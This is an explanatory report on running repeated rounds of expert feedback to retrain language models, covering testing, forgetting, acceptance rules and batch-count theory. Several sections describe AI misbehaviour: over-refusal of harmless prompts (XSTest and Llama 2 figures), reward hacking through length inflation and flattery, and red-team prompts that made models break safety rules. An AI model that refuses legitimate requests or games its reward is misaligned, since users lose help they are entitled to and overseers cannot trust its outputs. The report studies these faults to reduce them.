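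| Source of labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The targeted labels did slightly better than a full set of human labels, possibly because the method also filtered out noisy labels. The conversations come from the dataset Bai and colleagues collected with crowdworkers, so the savings may differ when specialists do the labelling.

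The human labels had little effect until the researchers gave them more weight. After five iterations on the conversations, accuracy was 87.7% when they repeated each human label four times and left out doubtful AI labels. It was 75.8% when they did neither, barely above the initial 75.0%. Repeating labels eight times gave worse results overall than repeating them four times. Heavy repetition helped in the early iterations, when there were few human labels, but hurt later, when the model began to overfit to them. Xu and colleagues recommend starting with more repetition and reducing it as labels accumulate.

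In one study, spreading the same number of labels over several iterations improved accuracy by up to 4.2% compared with collecting them all at once. Dividing them into still smaller batches made no clear difference, so the researchers suggest using about two batches.

The method could easily miss the headache pattern. If GPT-4o consistently prefers reassuring answers, the reward model will learn that preference, and the wrong labels will look the most dependable. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a small sample of the confident labels, less than 0.1% of the data. They found no serious disagreement in their experiments. For a failure pattern experts have already identified, the developer should check many more of the confident labels and choose pairs in which warning signs matter.

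### Testing the fix

To test whether the fix worked, the developer needs new cases from people who didn't write the training examples, because a model can learn the habits of particular writers, as Vidgen and colleagues found. Two of the four pharmacists could write the training material while the other two, without seeing it, write test cases from the definition in the taxonomy. The developer could also keep one symptom, such as back pain, out of the training data. If the model still asks about warning signs for back pain, it has learned a general habit rather than just a list of questions about headaches.

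Each test case should have a near miss, a closely related question that the old model usually answered correctly and the new model should still answer the same way. For example, the pharmacists might write 50 pairs of questions in which the model should ask about warning signs in one question, and the user has already ruled them out in the other.

| What the model does | Pairs before training | Pairs after training |
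|---|---|---|
| Asks only when it should | 8 | 38 |
| Asks both times | 2 | 8 |
| Asks neither time | 39 | 3 |
| Asks only when it shouldn't | 1 | 1 |

The new model asks in 46 of the 50 cases that need it, up from 10. But it answers only 41 of the 50 near misses directly, down from 47. It gets both questions right in only 38 of the 50 pairs, or 76%, so the first figure alone makes the fix look more complete than it is. With 50 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 86%.

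*StepSafe* shows how much a test without near misses can fail to detect. Gu and colleagues tested their monitor on 327 pairs from other datasets, each with one safe and one unsafe record from the same task. Training raised the share of unsafe records the model flagged only from 91.4% to 92.0%. But the share of pairs in which it classified both records correctly rose from 36.4% to 75.5%, because the untrained model had flagged both records in more than half of the pairs.

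Pharmacists should judge the test answers without the training rubric, since a model trained on a rubric can score well on it while its answers get worse. They should also read the eight pairs in which the new model asks both times. If most of those users ruled out a stiff neck in everyday words, such as "I can put my chin on my chest", the model probably needs more contrast cases with that kind of wording. The pharmacists should write new cases, because training on the failed test cases would make the test useless in the next round.

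## What retraining breaks

Retraining adjusts weights the model uses for everything it does, so fixing one failure pattern can spoil answers that were already right. In the invented case, for example, the model began asking adults their age when they had just stated it.

An overall test score can hide this. Suppose the old model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the new one answers 85. The new model may have fixed 5 answers and broken none, or fixed 15 and broken 10. Researchers call an answer that turns from right to wrong a negative flip, and they measure

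negative flip rate = answers that were right and are now wrong / answers that were right

If retraining breaks 10 of 80 previously correct answers, the rate is 12.5%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive versions of several openly available models. The older versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those solutions, or at least 8% in every case. In another test, a new version of the model Qwen changed its answer for the loudest animal on Earth from the blue whale to the howler monkey. These updates were whole new versions, which change a model much more than one round of feedback does.

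Some flips happen by chance. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 40, getting about 10 of them right. If it guesses again after retraining, it will get 7 or 8 of those 10 wrong, although it has forgotten nothing. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore subtracts an estimate of chance flips from its counts.

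### Forgetting

Training makes a model's output more like the examples it is given. If those examples include no poems, nothing in the training preserves the model's ability to write them.

Meta trained five successive versions of the Llama 2 chat model with human feedback. For each prompt, the latest version wrote several answers and a reward model picked the best. At first, the next version trained only on those answers. The third version was better overall but worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, report that this solved the problem, but they give no figures for the loss or the recovery.

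Meta's researchers also don't say what caused the loss of rhyming skill. One likely explanation is that they trained each version from the base model, so the third version could learn the second one's skills only from the selected answers. If few of those answers rhymed well, it had little to learn rhyming from.

Forgetting is usually milder than this history suggests. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models before and after common kinds of further training. Teaching models to follow instructions caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses in questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models tended to forget less. Some apparent losses reflected a change in how models answered rather than lost knowledge. For example, a model specialised in programming might answer a question about an American president and then add code, making the answer hard to extract.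 Averaging the weights of the old and new models, a popular remedy, did not reliably help.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Retaining by Doing*, that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning and taught the new task at least as well. They attribute this to training on answers that the current model wrote, and *RL's Razor* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. This is another reason for pharmacists to edit the model's answers instead of writing new ones, although an edited answer is only partly the model's own.

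Later training can also undo an earlier fix. *Safin-1.5* (2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory on a model of the same name, describes an attempt to remove dangerous biological knowledge from an earlier model. The earlier model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge fell from 82.6% to 56.9%, then rose back to 81.7% after ordinary further training. A developer who fixes the child-dose pattern in the first round should therefore still test for it in the fifth.

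### Over-correction

A model can learn a fix too broadly. Harmful and harmless requests often share words, and *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) cites evidence that models overgeneralise from such words instead of recognising harmful intent. A model trained to refuse questions about overdosing might also refuse a parent who asks for the maximum daily dose to avoid an overdose.

Touvron and colleagues tested the effect of safety data by training six versions of Llama 2 on the same roughly 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour and between 0% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. More safety data made the model much safer, and its average helpfulness score stayed the same. But false refusals, in which the model wrongly turns down a legitimate request, became more common. They remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data. The rate was much higher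 on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

A test made only of ordinary questions would have missed most of this damage. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found the same with two defences that developers can add without retraining the model. Both kept refusals below 1% on ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions, but they raised refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that resemble unsafe requests.

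Microsoft ran XSTest on its Phi-3 models and several others. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) reports how often each model refused the test's 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Gemma | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
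| Mistral | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Phi-2 | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Microsoft concludes that models which refuse more harmful prompts are also more likely to refuse harmless ones. This holds overall, but much of the pattern comes from the two models that refused almost nothing. Llama 3 refused slightly more harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium but only a fifth as many harmless ones. Because the comparison is between different models, it doesn't show how refusals changed from one round to the next.

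The best models of 2026 largely avoid the trade-off on XSTest. *Safin-1.5* reports that four leading models fully answered between 98.8% and 100% of the test's harmless prompts. One of the four, GPT-5.6-Luna, answered every harmless prompt and fully complied with none of the harmful requests in a separate test.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that added defences still tend to exchange one fault for the other. *OPIUM* (2026) examines steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes, without changing its weights. Standard steering reduced a small Qwen model's compliance with harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also reduced full compliance with harmless ones from 56.3% to 38.4%. OPIUM's version raised full compliance with harmless requests to 61.3%, but reduced harmful compliance only to 27.5%, losing most of the safety gain from standard steering. A developer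 who is retraining anyway can use contrast cases instead.

### Exploiting the feedback

Retraining can also lead to overoptimisation, and the best-documented example is answer length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that people tend to rate longer answers higher, reward models learn this preference, and language models then write longer answers with each iteration. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an experiment in which a reward based on length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning.

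Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the growth over three iterations. In each iteration after the first, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote pairs of answers, a fixed reward model chose the better of each pair, and the researchers trained the language model on the choices with DPO. They then repeated the experiment with a penalty for length from the second iteration onwards. If G is the gap between the two answers that ordinary DPO tries to widen, the new method minimises

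−log σ( β · G + α · ( |y⁺| − |y⁻| ) )

Here |y⁺| and |y⁻| are the lengths of the better and worse answers in tokens (words or pieces of words), and α is 0.02. If the better answer is 100 tokens longer, the sum increases by 2, and training pushes the model less towards that answer, as if it had already partly learned the preference. When G is zero, the push is 12% of its maximum strength, compared with 50% for answers of equal length and 88% when the better answer is 100 tokens shorter.

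The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Model | Average length (before training = 1) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Three iterations of DPO | 4.1 | 57.6% | 45.5% |
| Three iterations with length penalty | 1.5 | 50.3% | 50.5% |

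Without the correction, the model with the longest answers looks best. The penalty didn't prevent other damage. On a test of school mathematics, the penalised model's score rose from 72.0 to 73.7 in the first iteration, then fell to 65.8 by the third. The average over six standard tests fell by less than a point, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the drop in mathematics.

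Longer answers remain a problem with newer training methods. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that a common form of reinforcement learning doubled the average answer of the model Qwen3-8B from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Rescaling the reward according to length kept the average at 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on a test of difficult chat questions rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

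Developers should check whether their reward model favours long or short answers before they penalise length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. One picked the right solution 83.7% of the time when it was long but only 49.5% when it was short, which is no better than chance. The other four did better when the right solution was short. A length penalty used with any of those four could produce answers that are too brief.

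Length is easy to count, but a model can pick up subtler habits, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025. The pharmacists could check for such habits by comparing some pairs of old and new answers and noting what changed besides the intended fix.

### Keeping old examples and old tests

The simplest protection against forgetting is to keep training on earlier examples, as Meta did with the best answers from all versions of Llama 2. This isn't always enough. Dinan and colleagues kept all their earlier data, but their classifier still got worse at judging ordinary comments.

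The developer therefore needs a regression suite, a fixed set of cases to run after every change. In the invented example, the 255 answers that the pharmacists did not mark as faulty would be a good start. The suite should also include harmless questions that look risky, some tests of general ability and a record of average answer length. Even if none of the 255 answers becomes faulty after a change, the true rate could still be about 1%, so the most dangerous situations need extra cases.

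Urquhart, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, re-ran old cases in this way at an Irish hospital. They improved a prompt for summarising intensive-care patients' notes, without retraining any model. In each of five iterations, a model summarised one patient's stay, clinicians reviewed the summary, and the researchers changed the prompt. They then regenerated that summary to check whether it had improved, and every earlier summary to check whether any had become worse.

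Re-running old cases doesn't replace testing on unseen ones. The finished prompt did much worse on six new stays, where the best model, GPT-4, captured only 41.5% of the events that clinicians had listed as important. The new notes were mostly longer, up to 61,000 words compared with 27,000 during development. One of the fixes may also have gone too far. When clinicians complained of unnecessary information, the researchers asked for a "concise" summary, and evaluators later criticised the summaries for leaving out crucial details.

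Reviewers can provide some of those unseen cases without extra work. Meta used both the old and new versions of Llama 2 to write answers for the next batch of comparisons, so annotators compared the two versions on new prompts while producing training data.

### Deciding whether to accept an update

A workable rule for deciding whether a new model should replace the old one allows small drops in test scores. If ten independent scores are each as likely to dip slightly as to rise by chance, a rule that rejects any drop would accept a harmless update only 1 time in 1,024. Developers can also limit losses during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier training methods that hold the new model's negative flip rate at zero or below a chosen maximum.

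Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, built a complete cycle around an acceptance rule. AI systems do most of the work that expert reviewers would do. At the start of each round, automated red teaming collects requests that make the current model misbehave. The system then tries out different combinations of these examples and training methods in short runs, and trains the best one or two at full scale. If a candidate fails the rule, the system can revise the training up to three times, for example by adding harmless look-alike requests when the model refuses too much. To pass, a candidate must meet three conditions:

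- It resists harmful requests better than the current model.
- Its compliance with harmless prompts is no more than 3 percentage points below the initial model's.
- Its score for following instructions is no more than 3 percentage points below the initial model's.

The safest candidate that passes becomes the model for the next round. If none passes, the system keeps the current model and stops. The table compares four models before and after this process, using a kind of attack that the training had not included.

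| Model | Accepted rounds | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts answered | Science questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2 | 80.5% → 17.0% | 96.0% → 98.8% | 83.8% → 86.9% |
| Ministral | 2 | 100% → 27.7% | 96.0% → 93.2% | 71.2% → 66.2% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 98.7% → 37.7% | 96.4% → 98.4% | 87.4% → 88.4% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 64.8% → 43.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% | 72.2% → 73.7% |

The rule stopped at least one bad update. A candidate for Qwen followed instructions correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 98% for the initial model, so the system rejected it. After further training with reinforcement learning, the score recovered to 96% and the update passed. The rule didn't catch Ministral's losses of 5 points on science questions and 3.3 on a test of general knowledge, because it included neither test.

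The tests behind the rule were also small. With only 50 harmless prompts, each extra refusal lowers the score by 2 points, so a new model passes with one extra refusal but fails with two. If the initial model answers all 50 and the new model refuses 5% of such prompts, the new model would still pass about 28% of the time. A bad update is even more likely to pass when the system can choose among several candidates. Zheng and colleagues note that some of the prompts used to select models reappear in the final tests, which makes the results for harmless prompts and instructions less independent.

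*Safin-1.5* applies the same process to a modified version of Safin-1 and explains why the limits refer to the initial model. If each round could lose 3 points relative to the previous one, three rounds could lose 9. Yet the modified model's compliance with harmless prompts fell 8.4 points, from 95.2% to 86.8%, and the report doesn't explain how the update passed. The loss is 1.6 points when measured against the unmodified Safin-1, which scored 88.4%. A developer should therefore set both the baseline and the limit before the first round, because the choice of baseline can determine whether an update looks acceptable.

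If an update fixes a serious fault but breaks other answers, the developer could keep both models and send some questions to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this on a small scale, using signals such as the new model's confidence to guess which answers had flipped. No signal worked best for every task or update, so the developer would have to retest the signals after each retraining.

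## How many rounds help: controlled experiments

Two experiments measured the gain from each added round of feedback, and their results seem to conflict. In one, repeatedly updating the model began to help only after the fourth round and gave the best results by the twentieth. In the other, the gains leveled off after three rounds.

### Twenty rounds of attacks on ten passages

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, used a reading task in which a program decides whether a passage definitely implies a given sentence. They chose ten paragraphs from the online library Project Gutenberg and paid crowdworkers to write true and false sentences about them. The researchers built three training sets in parallel:

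- **Ordinary data:** workers wrote sentences without seeing any program.
- **Attacks on a fixed program:** workers saw how a program judged each sentence and earned a bonus for fooling it. The program never changed.
- **Attacks on an updated program:** workers had the same task, but after every round the researchers retrained the program on all the attacks collected so far.

Each set grew by 550 sentences per round for 20 rounds, and each round took about a day. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers threw out sentences on which the checkers disagreed too much. To compare the sets, eight researchers wrote a fixed test of 1,000 sentences without trying to fool any program.

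Ordinary data gave the most accurate program for the first four rounds, but then lost its advantage because further ordinary sentences added little while the attacks kept helping. After 20 rounds, the program trained on attacks against an updated program made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It judged 84.4% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 93.2% for people and an implied 79% or so for the program trained on ordinary data.

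The 26% combines the effect of writing attacks with the effect of updating the target. Comparing the two sets of attacks isolates the effect of rounds, because both sets had the same number of sentences but one was written against 20 versions of the target and the other against a single version. Updating gave a statistically significant improvement. Wallace and colleagues also trained a different program, ALBERT, on each finished set, and its accuracy gives an idea of the size of each effect.

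| | Ordinary data | Attacks on a fixed program | Attacks on an updated program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences left after checking | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Labels a program could guess without the passage | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| ALBERT's accuracy after training | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

For ALBERT, having workers write attacks added 1.5 percentage points, and updating the program they attacked added another 1.2, even though the set written against the updated program had the fewest usable sentences. The sentences also became more demanding. In the last round, one worker writing ordinary data gave the name of Michael Faraday's mother, while a worker attacking the updated program wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts," which a reader has to work out from what the passage says about the family.

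Attacks cost about twice as much per sentence as ordinary data, but Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value because ordinary data had stopped helping. Twenty rounds improved the program's performance on the ten paragraphs, but the improvement did not carry over to other texts. On two standard tests with different passages, all three final programs did about as well as the program the researchers had started with.

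The researchers stopped at 20 rounds because validation accuracy was beginning to level off. Their results support going well past four rounds on this task, but give little reason to expect that a thirtieth round would help much.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues ran four iterations of the full RLHF cycle, with 1,000 prompts each. A reward model with 7 billion parameters simulated the human raters. The reward models trained on its feedback had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the language model had 410 million. The researchers repeated almost every version eight times with different random seeds.

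After one iteration, the language model overoptimised badly. The simulated rater's average score for its answers fell below zero once its KL divergence from the starting point passed about 200. After four iterations, the score stayed positive even at that distance, because the reward model had learned to score the kind of answers the language model was now writing. Most of the improvement came early, and for most versions the gains shrank after the third iteration. Every version still overoptimised to some extent after the fourth.

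The researchers also varied what each iteration inherited from earlier ones.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest only, an equal sample from every iteration, or everything | Everything was clearly best |
| Reward model | Newest only, or several combined in different ways | Little difference with small reward models; combining helped more with larger ones |
| Starting point for the language model | The original model, the previous iteration's model, or a blend | The original model was the most reliable |

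When training continued from the previous iteration's language model, the new model kept the old one's faults. It overoptimised again in the second iteration, and its average score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Blending the weights of the old and new models worked better, but it could not fix the worst runs.

Theoretical work also suggests that errors can build up from round to round. In repeated DPO, the model from one round usually becomes the reference model for the next. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that any bias the model picked up from noisy preferences then becomes part of the next training objective. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that a related method, in which each model also writes the answers that people compare, can collapse or keep oscillating.

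Starting again from the original model avoids inheriting those faults, as long as the developer keeps the old training data. Bai and colleagues also trained a new model in each iteration. They worried that trained models would give crowdworkers too narrow a range of answers to compare, so they collected answers from several versions at once.

The plateau is weak evidence for stopping at three rounds. Only one round came after the third, so the experiment can't show whether the gains would have stayed small. The 410-million-parameter language model may also have been close to the best it could do. The simulated rater applied one standard throughout, whereas real experts often disagree and may change their standards as the answers improve.

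### Why the two results differ

The experiments conflict less than they appear to from their round counts. After four rounds, Wallace and colleagues had collected 2,200 attacks, and ordinary data was still producing better results. If they had stopped there, they would have concluded that attacking an updated program was a waste of money. Wolf and colleagues stopped after 4,000 preferences, so their experiment covers only the early part of Wallace and colleagues' range.

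In both experiments, more rounds also meant more data, so it is hard to tell whether the model improved because the feedback was fresh or because there was more of it. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that both matter. When they trained the reward model only on the newest preferences, which kept its training set the same size, the results were still much better than those of the first iteration. Keeping all the preferences improved them further. They did not run a version that collected all 4,000 preferences from the original model, which would have separated the two effects.

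The two studies also differed in what each round added. Wallace and colleagues' workers wrote new sentences every round and had a financial incentive to find whatever the latest program got wrong. In Wolf and colleagues' procedure, the prompts stay the same and only the answers change between iterations. If none of the prompts involves a child's dose, rerunning them will not reveal that the model gets the dose wrong. The gains could therefore flatten while the model still has many faults.

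The breadth of the task matters too. Wallace and colleagues collected 11,000 sentences for ten passages, which left almost 700 usable attacks per passage after checking. Spread over 1,000 passages, the same number of sentences would give only 11 per passage before checking. A broad task might therefore need many more rounds, or much larger ones, before attacks became more useful than ordinary data.

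Finally, the experiments measured different things. Wallace and colleagues scored every program on the same sentences with known answers. Wolf and colleagues also kept their test prompts fixed, but a simulated rater scored each new model's responses, and those scores depended on how hard the researchers had optimised the model. Part of the improvement was in the reward model's resistance to overoptimisation. Wallace and colleagues' program learned directly from labelled sentences, so it had no reward model to exploit.

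Results can also look different when the test changes every round. Attacks fooled Wallace and colleagues' updated program less often over time, as Dinan and colleagues also found with theirs, partly because the program improved and partly because the workers faced a harder target. A developer needs a fixed test to measure how much the model has improved and new attacks to find its remaining faults.

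This suggests that a plateau on familiar questions is a reason for developers to change the questions before ending the rounds. Neither experiment tested this directly, since neither switched to a new kind of material after its gains flattened.

### Splitting a fixed budget

A developer with a limited number of expert hours has to choose between a few large rounds and many small ones. Suppose the pharmacists can review 1,200 answers. If they review them all in one round, they never see an answer from the retrained model. With two equal rounds, 600 of the answers come from the retrained model. With R equal rounds, the share of answers that come from a retrained model is (R − 1)/R.

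But each round also gets smaller. Suppose retraining introduces a fault that affects 2% of answers, and the pharmacists need to see it five times in one round to recognise it as a pattern. The table shows how likely they are to recognise the pattern in a single round of reviewing the faulty model.

| Rounds | Reviews per round | Share of reviews spent on retrained models | Expected cases per round | Chance of at least five cases |
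|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 0% | – | – |
| 2 | 600 | 50% | 12 | 99% |
| 3 | 400 | 67% | 8 | 90% |
| 4 | 300 | 75% | 6 | 72% |
| 6 | 200 | 83% | 4 | 37% |
| 12 | 100 | 92% | 2 | 5% |

Multiplying the share of fresh reviews by the chance of spotting the pattern gives a rough score for each plan. Three rounds score highest at 60%, ahead of four at 54% and two at 50%. Six rounds score 31% and twelve score 5%.

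The best number of rounds depends heavily on how common the fault is. If a fault affects 5% of answers, a round of 200 reviews has a 97% chance of including at least five cases, and six rounds score highest, at 81%. If it affects 0.5% of answers, even a round of 600 reviews would include only three cases on average.

The calculation understates what small rounds can find. If a fault survives several retrainings, the pharmacists can pool their cases across rounds and recognise it later. They can also choose to read answers where they suspect a fault. If the model mishandles 10% of questions about children, for example, reviewing 100 answers to such questions gives a 98% chance of finding at least five cases. This favours a large first round with a broad sample, followed by smaller rounds on questions where the pharmacists expect faults.

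In another respect the calculation is too generous, because it leaves out the check for regressions that every retraining needs. If the pharmacists spend 100 reviews on each check, the checks use 400 of the 1,200 reviews over four rounds and all of them over twelve.

Very small rounds can also make training unstable. *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models* (2025) tried updating a model after different fractions of its dataset. Updating after every 5% gave unstable results, while 20% was enough for the model to learn from each batch. Updating after every 20% means five updates in one pass through the data, compared with the two batches that Xu and colleagues recommend for their method of targeted labelling.

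### How many batches a simple problem needs

Statisticians have worked out exactly how much extra rounds help in a much simpler problem. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) was motivated mainly by clinical trials, where doctors treat patients in batches and see the results only after each batch ends, before they plan the next. Suppose the doctors have T patients and two treatments, and don't know which treatment is better.

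In the strategy that Perchet and colleagues analysed, doctors give each treatment to half of the first batch and then run a statistical test. If one treatment is clearly better, everyone else gets it. Otherwise, the doctors split the next batch in the same way. Before the last batch, they commit to whichever treatment has done better on average.

Regret is the total benefit that patients lose, on average, compared with giving everyone the better treatment from the start. With M batches of well-chosen sizes, the worst-case regret grows roughly as

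T^(1 / (2 − 2^(1−M)))

If doctors could see the results after every patient, it would grow roughly as the square root of T. The table applies both formulas to a million patients, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Batches | Approximate worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| One per patient | 1,000 |

The second batch removes 99% of the regret, and batches beyond the fourth or fifth add little. In general, the number of batches needed to come close to the ideal grows as log log T, where T is the number of patients. With base-2 logarithms, log log T is about 4.3 for a million patients and 4.9 for a billion.

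The batches should be very unequal. With three batches and a million patients, the first should end after roughly 2,700 patients and the second after roughly 139,000. The small first batch limits the harm if one treatment is much worse, and the larger second batch can detect a smaller difference.

*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended these results to any number of treatments and found that doctors gain almost nothing from adjusting batch sizes as results come in. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) found the same log log T growth in a more flexible setting.

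The log log T result covers the worst case over all possible differences between treatments. When one treatment is much better than the rest, a strategy that checks results constantly can do far better than the worst case. Gao and colleagues show that matching that strategy takes more batches, about log T. For a million patients, log T is about 14.

In *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022), Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan found similar growth for feedback that compares pairs, as it does for most reward models. Their bound on regret contains the factor T^(1/B), where T is the number of comparisons and B is the number of rounds. For a million comparisons, this factor is 1,000 with two rounds, 32 with four and 2.7 with 14. More rounds are needed when the options share many features that affect the outcome. According to *Batched Neural Bandits* (2021), the number of rounds is roughly proportional to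 the number of relevant dimensions multiplied by log T.

These numbers are not recommendations for expert review, which differs from a clinical trial in three ways. The treatments in a trial stay the same, so every result remains valid, whereas retraining replaces the model and makes some of the feedback obsolete. Pharmacists also have to discover faults that nobody has listed, while doctors choose from a fixed list of treatments. Finally, regret measures the harm to patients during the trial, but a bad answer that a pharmacist reads before release harms nobody. The advice to begin with a tiny batch therefore doesn't apply to expert review, and a broad first round makes more sense.

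The theory makes it plausible that the first chance to react to results is worth far more than the fifth. Gains also shrink in the fixed-budget calculation, where going from one round to two raises the share of fresh reviews by 50 percentage points, while going from four to five raises it by only 5.

### Experiments with equal budgets

The most useful experiments for a developer would give every version the same amount of feedback and vary only the number of rounds. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, came close to this at Google DeepMind. They trained Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on up to 200,000 choices between pairs of answers and compared three schedules:

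- **One batch:** all the answers come from the original model.
- **Periodic retraining:** the researchers train a new model after every 25,600 choices, which makes about eight rounds.
- **Continuous updates:** the model changes after every 64 choices, or more than 3,000 times in total.

Periodic retraining and continuous updates both did much better than a single batch with the same number of choices. Asghari and colleagues explain that periodic retraining helps more as the rounds get shorter, but shorter rounds require more computation because each one trains new models from scratch on all the data so far. Continuous updates avoid this retraining by adjusting the existing models, but earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers prevented the collapse by slightly strengthening the training signal in favour of the answers the model had sampled.

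Selecting which answers the rater compared brought another large gain. For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 answers. One hundred small networks attached to the reward model predicted which of any two answers the rater would prefer. The rater saw the pair on which their predictions varied most. With continuous updates and this selection method, fewer than 20,000 choices matched the result of 200,000 choices in a single batch.

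An expert panel could copy the selection method more easily than the schedule. The pharmacists' budget of 1,200 reviews is less than a twentieth of one periodic round, but they could still skip pairs of answers that differ only in wording and judge those where the reward model's predictions are uncertain. *PILAF* (2025) also supports choosing pairs carefully. It compared several ways of picking pairs for a second iteration of DPO, using the same model from the first iteration for each. Its own selection method had the best balance between a high reward and staying close to the starting model.

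One round of new comparisons can greatly reduce the amount of feedback needed. *LIONs* (2024) started with a model trained on 10,000 existing comparisons. Training it on 10,000 comparisons of its own new answers gave about the same results on chat tests as training on 100,000 existing ones. The new comparisons made little difference on tests of knowledge and core abilities, which suggests that preference rounds are unlikely to fill gaps in what a model knows.

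All these experiments used automatic raters. Asghari and colleagues' rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It also scored the final models, so learning to satisfy any preference it doesn't share with people would have raised the scores without improving the answers. Such experiments also tend to be short, so they provide little evidence about a tenth round. *LIONs* ran one iteration of fresh feedback, *PILAF* compared methods in the second iteration, Liu and colleagues' study of answer length ran three, and Wolf and colleagues ran four.

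The comparisons with human raters are older. When Bai and colleagues compared equal-sized datasets, feedback spread over several stages did better, but they tested only two schedules. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* retrained its reward model 19 times after the initial training, at evenly spaced points as new labels arrived. On the two writing-style tasks, this made no difference compared with using a single batch of labels. With 5,000 labels in each group, people preferred the single-batch model 50% of the time on one task and 48% on the other. Quadrupling the single batch to 20,000 labels also changed almost nothing.

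None of these experiments took its feedback from domain experts. Wallace and colleagues' specialists wrote only the test, and the people who supplied training data in the other studies were crowdworkers or hired labellers. No published experiment appears to give professionals such as doctors or lawyers a fixed number of reviews and vary how many rounds the reviews are spread over. Professionals might need fewer rounds than crowdworkers because they can explain the cause of an error as well as mark it. But they might need more if the faults that only they can recognise are rare and appear only after the obvious ones are fixed.

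## What developers measure from round to round, and when to stop

Some developers have published what they measured while running several rounds on a real model. Most of these projects were much larger than the controlled experiments, and some involved domain experts. But no developer repeated its project with fewer rounds, so these records are more useful for deciding what to measure than how many rounds to run.

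### Fourteen batches of feedback on Llama 2

Meta's account of Llama 2, by Touvron and colleagues, is the most detailed. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons between pairs of answers in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last because Meta kept adding annotators and they worked faster with practice. Meta used this feedback to train five successive versions of the chat model, roughly one for every three batches.

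Meta also ran repeated red-teaming exercises with more than 350 people, including experts in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. It tracked how many times per hour each person found a prompt that made the model break its safety rules. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the average fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several exercises.

Meta's second measure was the share of successful prompts from one exercise that no longer worked on the next model, which averaged 90%. This is a weaker measure of progress than the hourly rate, because Meta trained on data from the exercises and a model could do well by learning to handle those particular prompts. The hourly rate is harder to improve that way, since people look for new failures in every exercise. But Touvron and colleagues give only its first and last values and don't say how many hours people spent searching.

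The type of failure also changed. Early models gave unsafe answers without comment. Slightly later ones tended to say that the content was inappropriate but supply it anyway. The latest models no longer did this. Counting violations would not show the progress between the first two stages, when the models learned to recognise inappropriate content.

Meta mostly used its own reward models to choose between candidate models, and had people judge only the major versions. To check for overoptimisation, Meta also scored the answers with a second reward model trained on public data, and found no growing gap between the two sets of scores.

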